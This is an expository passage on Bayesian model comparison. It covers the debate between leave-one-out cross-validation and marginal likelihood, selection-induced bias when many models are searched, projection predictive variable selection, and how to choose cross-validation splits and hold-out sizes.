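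The second example is a coin that lands heads exactly half the time. Leave-one-out support for a probability of 1/2 again approaches 1 nat, whereas the marginal likelihood favours it by about 80 to 1 after 10,000 tosses. With some priors, more confirming data reduces the leave-one-out support. In the swan example, a prior that favours probabilities near 0 and 1 (Jeffreys's prior) gives the law a lead of 0.69 nats after one white swan, and the lead falls towards 0.5 as more white swans are observed.

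Gronau and Wagenmakers attribute these results to the training data. Both models are given every observation except one before making a prediction, which helps a flexible model but can't help a law with no parameters to estimate. They suggest that a flexible model might have to be penalized for this advance information.

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) reply in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* that the examples assume an M-closed case, while real problems are almost always M-open. In an M-open case, marginal likelihoods eventually give all the weight to the candidate closest to the truth, even if that candidate is far from it.

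Vehtari and colleagues also argue that the difference between the coin models becomes unimportant as the tosses accumulate. The flexible model's estimate approaches 1/2, so they see little difference between reporting that model and reporting the law that the probability is exactly 1/2. They recommend reporting the uncertainty in a leave-one-out comparison and selecting neither model when there is no clear winner. For nested models they usually prefer the larger one, after checking it, because fixing a parameter can make predictions too confident. They accept that cross-validation is bad at detecting small differences, which they describe as the drawback of not trusting any model.

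In an earlier blog post, *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Vehtari was surprised that the weights were as high as 0.731, since the models make nearly the same predictions. Part of the reason is that the data were perfectly balanced. Real tosses of a fair coin would give an average lead of half a nat, which corresponds to a weight of 0.62. Balanced data would also increase the fair model's lead in the die example, from 49.5 nats to 99 if every face came up equally often.

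In *Rejoinder* (2019), Gronau and Wagenmakers answer that mathematical psychology aims to explain behaviour, and that prediction is mainly a way of testing explanations. They also reject the argument from M-open cases, because they say Bayes' rule compares the relative plausibility of models and doesn't require any of them to be true. They argue that if a prior over models makes no sense when all the models are wrong, then a prior over the parameters of a wrong model makes no sense either, and leave-one-out uses such priors too.

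Gronau and Wagenmakers' best example concerns stacking, which Vehtari and colleagues recommend for combining models. Stacking takes a weighted average of the models' predictions, using the weights that give the best leave-one-out score. Gronau and Wagenmakers took 10 successes in 20 trials and compared three models, in which the success probability was below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, or above 0.75. The middle model had a posterior probability of 0.99, but stacking gave it a weight of zero and each of the others one half.

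This happens because 9 successes in 19 trials remain after one success is left out, so the middle model gives the missing success a probability of only 0.479. The outer models give it 0.221 and 0.776, which average 0.498. The combination predicts slightly better, but its weights aren't evidence of which model is plausible. Vehtari and colleagues proposed stacking for prediction, and this example is no reason to avoid it for forecasting.

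Looking at the estimate is enough for many purposes. After 10,000 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, a 95% interval for the probability runs from 0.49 to 0.51, and a gambler may not care where in that range the probability lies. But the interval can't distinguish exactly 1/2 from 0.501, and sometimes the scientific question is whether the probability is exactly 1/2. Gronau and Wagenmakers describe an experiment on extrasensory perception in which pictures appear in random order, half on each side of a screen. Without extrasensory perception, the probability of guessing the side correctly is exactly 1/2. Marginal likelihood can give that value growing support as data accumulate, which neither leave-one-out nor an interval can do.

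### How much the answer depends on the prior

How strongly the marginal likelihood supports a fair die depends on the alternative. Under the uniform prior, very uneven dice are normal, with a typical face's probability varying by about 100% of its average value. A manufacturer might expect deviations of only 1%. The table shows approximately how far ahead the fair model would be after 10,000 rolls of a fair die if the frequency model used a narrower prior.

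| Typical deviation under the prior | Fair model's lead in marginal likelihood | Fair model's expected lead on 10,000 new rolls |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (uniform prior) | 187 | 49 |
| 10% | 10 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The lead of 187 nats is therefore strong evidence against a grossly uneven die, but it can't show that the die is exactly fair. If the alternative allows only deviations of about 1%, 10,000 rolls provide almost no evidence either way. The prior also affects the predictions, but this effect fades with more rolls. The lead on new data would eventually approach 49.5 nats under all three priors, while the differences between the marginal likelihoods would remain.

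The statistician Radford Neal gives this dependence as a reason for using test sets. A Bayesian comparison based only on the training data may need a model and priors that express almost exactly what the analyst knows about the problem, and the analyst may not be able to specify them that well. Neal adds that the program doing the calculation could contain a bug, which is another reason to test its predictions before relying on them.

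In reply to such concerns, Gronau and Wagenmakers argue that priors can express real theories, and that analysts should repeat the calculation with a range of plausible priors. If the conclusion changes, reasonable people could disagree about what the data mean. For the die, this check would show that the answer depends on whether the alternative is a badly made die or a slightly imperfect one.

Fong and Holmes suggest a compromise that leaves out the earliest predictions, similar to the conditional marginal likelihood of Lotfi and colleagues. In their straight-line example, the very wide prior lowered the true model's score by 5.2 nats, and the model lost its lead. When they always trained on at least 10% of the data, the prior lowered the score by only about half a nat, and the true model stayed ahead.

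But if the minimum training set is a fixed share of the data, the method is no longer consistent. For the fair die, a 10% minimum would limit the fair model's lead to 49.5 ln 10, or 114 nats. One of Fong and Holmes's suggested defaults avoids this by capping the minimum at ten observations per parameter, or 990 rolls. With the uniform prior, the fair model's lead would then be roughly 110 nats at 10,000 rolls and 220 at 100,000, and would keep growing.

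## Choosing among many models with the same held-out data

The comparisons of dice and coins involved only two or three models. An analyst deciding which of 100 measurements to include in a regression has about 10³⁰ possible models. Cross-validation can fairly estimate how well any one of them predicts new data. But if the analyst scores many models and keeps the best, that model's score is no longer a fair estimate, because chance probably improved it.

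Suppose 1,000 people forecast 100 tosses of a fair coin. Before each toss, each person picks heads or tails at random and gives that side a probability of 0.6. Nobody has any skill, so each person's expected total log score is −71.4 nats, with a standard deviation of about 2. The table shows what happens when we pick the person with the best score.

| People | Expected best score | Winner's lead over a forecast of 0.5 | Winner's expected lead on 100 new tosses |
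|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −71.4 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −70.2 | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| 10 | −68.2 | 1.1 | −2.0 |
| 100 | −66.3 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 1,000 | −64.8 | 4.5 | −2.0 |

These are held-out scores, since everyone made their forecasts before the tosses. With 1,000 people, the winner's score still overestimates their future performance by 6.5 nats. Statisticians call this selection-induced bias. We would also have chosen badly, because always forecasting 0.5 predicts better than the winner. Citing the winning score as evidence of skill would be circular validation, like citing a low BIC to confirm the number of groups we chose by minimizing it.

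Neuroscientists call a similar mistake circular analysis, or "double dipping", after a 2009 article by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. Suppose a brain scan covers 10,000 voxels (small cubes of tissue), none of which responds to a picture. A researcher selects the 100 voxels with the largest apparent responses and averages those responses. The average will be about 2.7 times the standard error of a single voxel's measurement, but the same voxels will average close to zero in a second scan. Although the researcher has selected data instead of a model, the error has the same cause. Choosing the voxels in one scan and measuring their response in another avoids it.

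### Searching for useful variables

Piironen and Vehtari tested how much selection-induced bias matters in regression. They simulated data with 100 variables, only 15 of which affected the outcome, and noise made up 30% of the outcome's variance. They generated 50 data sets for each combination of sample size (100, 200 or 400) and correlation between variables. They then tested the chosen models on 1,000 new observations.

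Most of the methods used forward search, which starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the score. Adding all 100 variables this way requires comparing 5,050 models. With 100 observations, searches guided by ten-fold cross-validation or WAIC chose models that predicted about as badly as a model with no variables, or worse. These methods performed reasonably well only with 400 observations.

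Piironen and Vehtari report that cross-validation scores "dramatically overestimated" how well the models found by the variable search would predict. The gap between the cross-validation and test scores shrank as the sample grew but was still visible at 400 observations. The two scores were nearly equal on average for the model with no variables and the model with all of them. Because neither model involved any selection, this is good evidence that the search caused the bias.

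An irrelevant variable can do more harm than a lucky forecaster, because the regression also fits a coefficient to the chance pattern. Suppose the variable has no real effect, but its estimated coefficient is z standard errors from zero. In a large sample, adding the variable changes the two scores by about

leave-one-out: z²/2 − 1

same number of new observations: −z²/2.

When a variable has no effect, looking more useful means that it predicts worse. Among 100 unrelated variables with no effect, the largest z² averages about 7.7, so the best-looking variable appears to improve predictions by 2.8 nats on average but actually makes them worse by 3.8.

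Piironen and Vehtari found similar problems in real data. The bias was considerable in three of the four classification data sets, including one from an ovarian cancer study with 1,536 variables and 54 observations.

### Correcting for selection

The simplest way to score the chosen model fairly is to use a final test set. The analyst sets some data aside, makes every choice using the rest, and scores only the chosen model on the test set. If the score is disappointing and the analyst goes back to try other models, the test set has become part of the selection, and a fair score requires new data. A final test set also leaves less data for fitting and choosing models.

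Nested cross-validation avoids setting aside one fixed test set. The analyst divides the data into, say, ten parts, runs the whole search, including its own cross-validation, on nine of them, and scores the chosen model on the tenth. Repeating this with each part left out in turn gives an estimate of how well the search procedure performs, although the search may choose different variables each time. Nesting also requires much more computation. A full forward search through 100 variables with ten-fold cross-validation requires 50,500 model fits, and nesting it in another ten folds requires 505,000 more. Vehtari points out that nested cross-validation helps to estimate the overfitting from selection but doesn't remove it.

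McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, propose a correction that needs no extra model fits. They start by asking how large the best lead over a baseline model would be if none of the C candidates were really better. If the leads vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the expected best lead is about

Sσ, where S = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2C)).

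Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. S is 0.67 for two candidates, 2.58 for 100 and 3.29 for 1,000. McLatchie and Vehtari estimate σ from the better half of the candidates, because chance leads tend to have a longer tail on that side. If the best lead is smaller than Sσ, they subtract 1.5 × Sσ from it. They subtract more than the expected lead because, as in the example with irrelevant variables, a model that looks better by chance tends to predict worse. The factor of 1.5 comes from a correlation of about −0.8 that Watanabe found in one example, and McLatchie and Vehtari acknowledge that the correlation could differ elsewhere.

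For the 100 irrelevant variables, σ is about 1.06, so Sσ is 2.7, close to the true average of 2.8. The correction subtracts 4.1, but the actual bias is 6.7. A chance lead will also often exceed Sσ, because Sσ is only an average, and the method then leaves that lead uncorrected. In simulations like Piironen and Vehtari's, the correction located the point where extra variables stopped helping, but it underestimated the bias when there were as many variables as observations. It is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop searching than for estimating the winner's performance exactly.

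The bias is often too small to need correcting. McLatchie and Vehtari consider it negligible for two models. In one of their simulations, with 100 observations and 100 candidate models, choosing by the leave-one-out score became safe once the one useful variable explained about 9% of the outcome's variance.

Averaging and projection improve the predictions themselves. Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of many models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. In Piironen and Vehtari's simulations, no selection method did better on average than this combination. They conclude that the main reason to select variables should be to simplify the model, not to improve its predictions.

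To simplify the model, they recommend projection. The analyst first builds a reference model that includes all the variables, or averages over the possible combinations. Each smaller model is then fitted to the reference model's predictions instead of the original outcomes. For a linear regression, this means choosing coefficients that bring the smaller model's predictions, gᵢ, as close as possible to the reference model's predictions, fᵢ. The smaller model's noise variance is the reference model's variance plus the remaining mismatch:

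σ_small² = σ_ref² + (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − gᵢ)².

The information lost is ½ ln(σ_small²/σ_ref²) nats per observation. If the reference variance is 1 and the mismatch adds 0.1, the loss is about 0.05 nats. The search selects variables that keep this loss small. It is less likely to fit chance patterns in the outcomes, because the reference model has already smoothed many of them out.

Even with 100 observations, projection found models with about 10 to 15 variables that predicted almost as well as the model average. Selecting every variable with a posterior probability of at least one half also worked better than cross-validation in the simulations. However, it did badly on the two cancer data sets, where almost no variable reached that threshold.

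Projection judges the smaller models against the reference model, so if the reference model is wrong, they will repeat its errors. Piironen and Vehtari therefore stress checking the reference model, and they recommend using cross-validation outside the search to decide how many variables to keep. Once projection has ordered the variables, only 101 models need to be compared instead of 5,050, so luck has much less influence on the choice.

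### When a lead is large enough

Even with only two models, the standard error of the difference in their scores can be misleading. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) identifies three situations where this happens: the models make similar predictions, the data contain outliers that the models don't allow for, or there are fewer than about 100 observations.

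The irrelevant variable shows why similar models are hard to compare. The model that includes it has a leave-one-out lead of z²/2 − 1 and a true lead of −z²/2, so the error is z² − 1, which has a standard deviation of 1.4. The usual standard error is about |z|, which is less than 1.4 in 84% of samples. The error also has a long tail on one side, and Sivula and colleagues prove that in such cases the skew remains however much data there is.

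Vehtari treats a difference of less than 4 nats between two models' log scores as small. The standard error of such a difference may be wrong, but the models predict about equally well, so the choice matters little for prediction. If the difference is larger than 4 nats, the analyst should compare it with its standard error, which is fairly reliable when there are more than 100 observations and the models are not seriously misspecified.

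*Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (Vehtari, 2025) compares models of the energy content of milk from 17 primate species. A model using body mass and the relative size of the neocortex (the outer part of the brain) scored 4.0 nats higher than a model using neither, with a standard error of 2.4 nats for the difference. Without any adjustment, these figures give a 95% probability that the larger model predicts better. Because the sample is small, Vehtari suggests doubling the standard error as a rough precaution, which lowers the probability to about 80%.

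Outliers can also hide a real difference. In a study of 18 people with restricted sleep, Vehtari compared a model in which everyone's reactions slowed at the same rate with one in which the rate varied from person to person. The second model led by 13 nats, with a standard error of 9.8, but two observations were clear outliers. After Vehtari switched both models to the heavy-tailed t distribution, the lead rose to 45 nats, with a standard error of 8.6.

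The threshold of 4 nats is meant for comparing two models, not for searching through hundreds. In a large sample, one irrelevant variable has a 0.16% chance of appearing to improve the score by more than 4 nats. The chance that at least one does so is about 15% with 100 irrelevant variables and about 79% with 1,000. Also requiring the lead to be at least twice its standard error would reduce the 79% to about 1%. However, McLatchie and Vehtari warn that such rules can stop a search too early when many variables each provide a little information. Sivula and colleagues advise against using cross-validation directly to choose among many models, and recommend projection instead.

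### What to leave out when observations are linked

A held-out observation may be easy to predict because closely related observations remain in the training data. Suppose a series moves by a random step with variance σ² each day. Predicting tomorrow from today gives an error variance of σ². But if the analyst leaves out one day in the middle of the series, the model can use the days on both sides, and the error variance is σ²/2. The leave-one-out score will therefore be about 0.35 nats per day better than the score for one-day-ahead forecasts.

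Leave-one-out is still the right test for some tasks, such as restoring a damaged section of a music recording, where the sound before and after the gap is available. For forecasting, *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (2019) recommends leave-future-out cross-validation, which uses only earlier observations for each forecast. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's test on air passengers does the same.

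The held-out data may also need to include whole groups, such as all of one patient's measurements when the aim is to predict for new patients. For opinion polls, Vehtari suggests leaving out an American state to see whether the model can generalise from the other states. For spatial data, leaving out whole regions tests predictions for places without nearby measurements.

These tests are usually harder to compute. Removing a whole group can greatly change the estimates specific to that group, so importance sampling from the full posterior usually fails unless the analyst averages over those estimates, as with the roach model's intercepts. The tests may also provide fewer independent results than they appear to. If the analyst scores each person's measurements jointly, 18 people provide only 18 scores, however many measurements each person has.

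A split that matches the prediction task isn't always best for choosing a model, although matching is the usual advice. Vehtari describes a finding by Cooper and colleagues, whose work on time series includes *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023). They found that K-fold cross-validation with a joint log score can choose the right model more often than leave-future-out, even when the goal is to forecast the future, because the K-fold results vary less by chance.

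A joint log score uses the probability of the whole held-out block, including the dependence between its observations. Suppose two neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.9. Two models give the correct distribution for each observation separately, but only one includes the correlation. The models get equal scores when the observations are scored one at a time, but the joint score is higher for the model with the correlation, by an average of 0.83 nats per pair.

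A biased method can rank models more reliably than an unbiased one if its estimates vary less. Suppose one model's true lead is 3 nats. An unbiased method that estimates this lead with a standard deviation of 4 nats will choose the wrong model about 23% of the time. A method that estimates the lead as 2 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 1, will do so about 2% of the time. But the second method underestimates the lead on average, so an analyst who also wants to know how well the chosen model will forecast still needs a test that matches the task.

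### How much to leave out

Holding out more data leaves less for fitting the model, but holding out very little can make the test result less certain. McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, propose choosing the hold-out size, m, that minimises

L(m) + 4σ²L(m)/m.

L(m) is the model's mean squared error beyond the unavoidable noise, and σ² is the variance of that noise. The second term measures the uncertainty of a test on m observations. The analyst usually has to assume a value for σ², so McAlinn and Takanashi recommend trying a range of values.

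For predicting the ages of 4,177 abalone, a type of shellfish, the best held-out set size for a linear regression ranged from 221 to 951 (about 19 to 4 folds) as the assumed σ² rose from 0.01 to 1. For a random forest, a more flexible method that averages many decision trees, the best size ranged from 143 to 450 (about 29 to 9 folds). These sizes were smaller because the random forest needed more training data. Across five data sets, the best choice was usually between 4 and 20 folds and never leave-one-out or two folds.

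The formula gives the uncertainty of a single held-out set, which partly explains the result for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out tests one abalone at a time but averages the results of all 4,177 tests, so the formula greatly overstates its uncertainty. McAlinn and Takanashi acknowledge that their bound is conservative for K-fold cross-validation. Their results also concern squared error, whereas Sivula and colleagues say that with the log score, Bayesian leave-one-out tends to vary less than Bayesian K-fold cross-validation.

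The formula also depends on the units. Measuring age in months instead of years multiplies the first term by 144 and the second by 20,736, which favours a larger hold-out set. McAlinn and Takanashi's σ² therefore reflects both the data and how much the analyst wants to avoid uncertainty.

Their analysis of cancer mutations gives a stronger reason to try several splits. They looked for mutational signatures, which are patterns of DNA changes left by particular processes, and counted a signature as reliably present if the model selected it in at least 70% of tumours. Predictive accuracy was almost the same for a wide range of fold counts, but three signatures, SBS24, SBS39 and SBS49, passed the threshold with five folds and not with two. A biologist who tried only one split could not have known that the conclusion depended on it.
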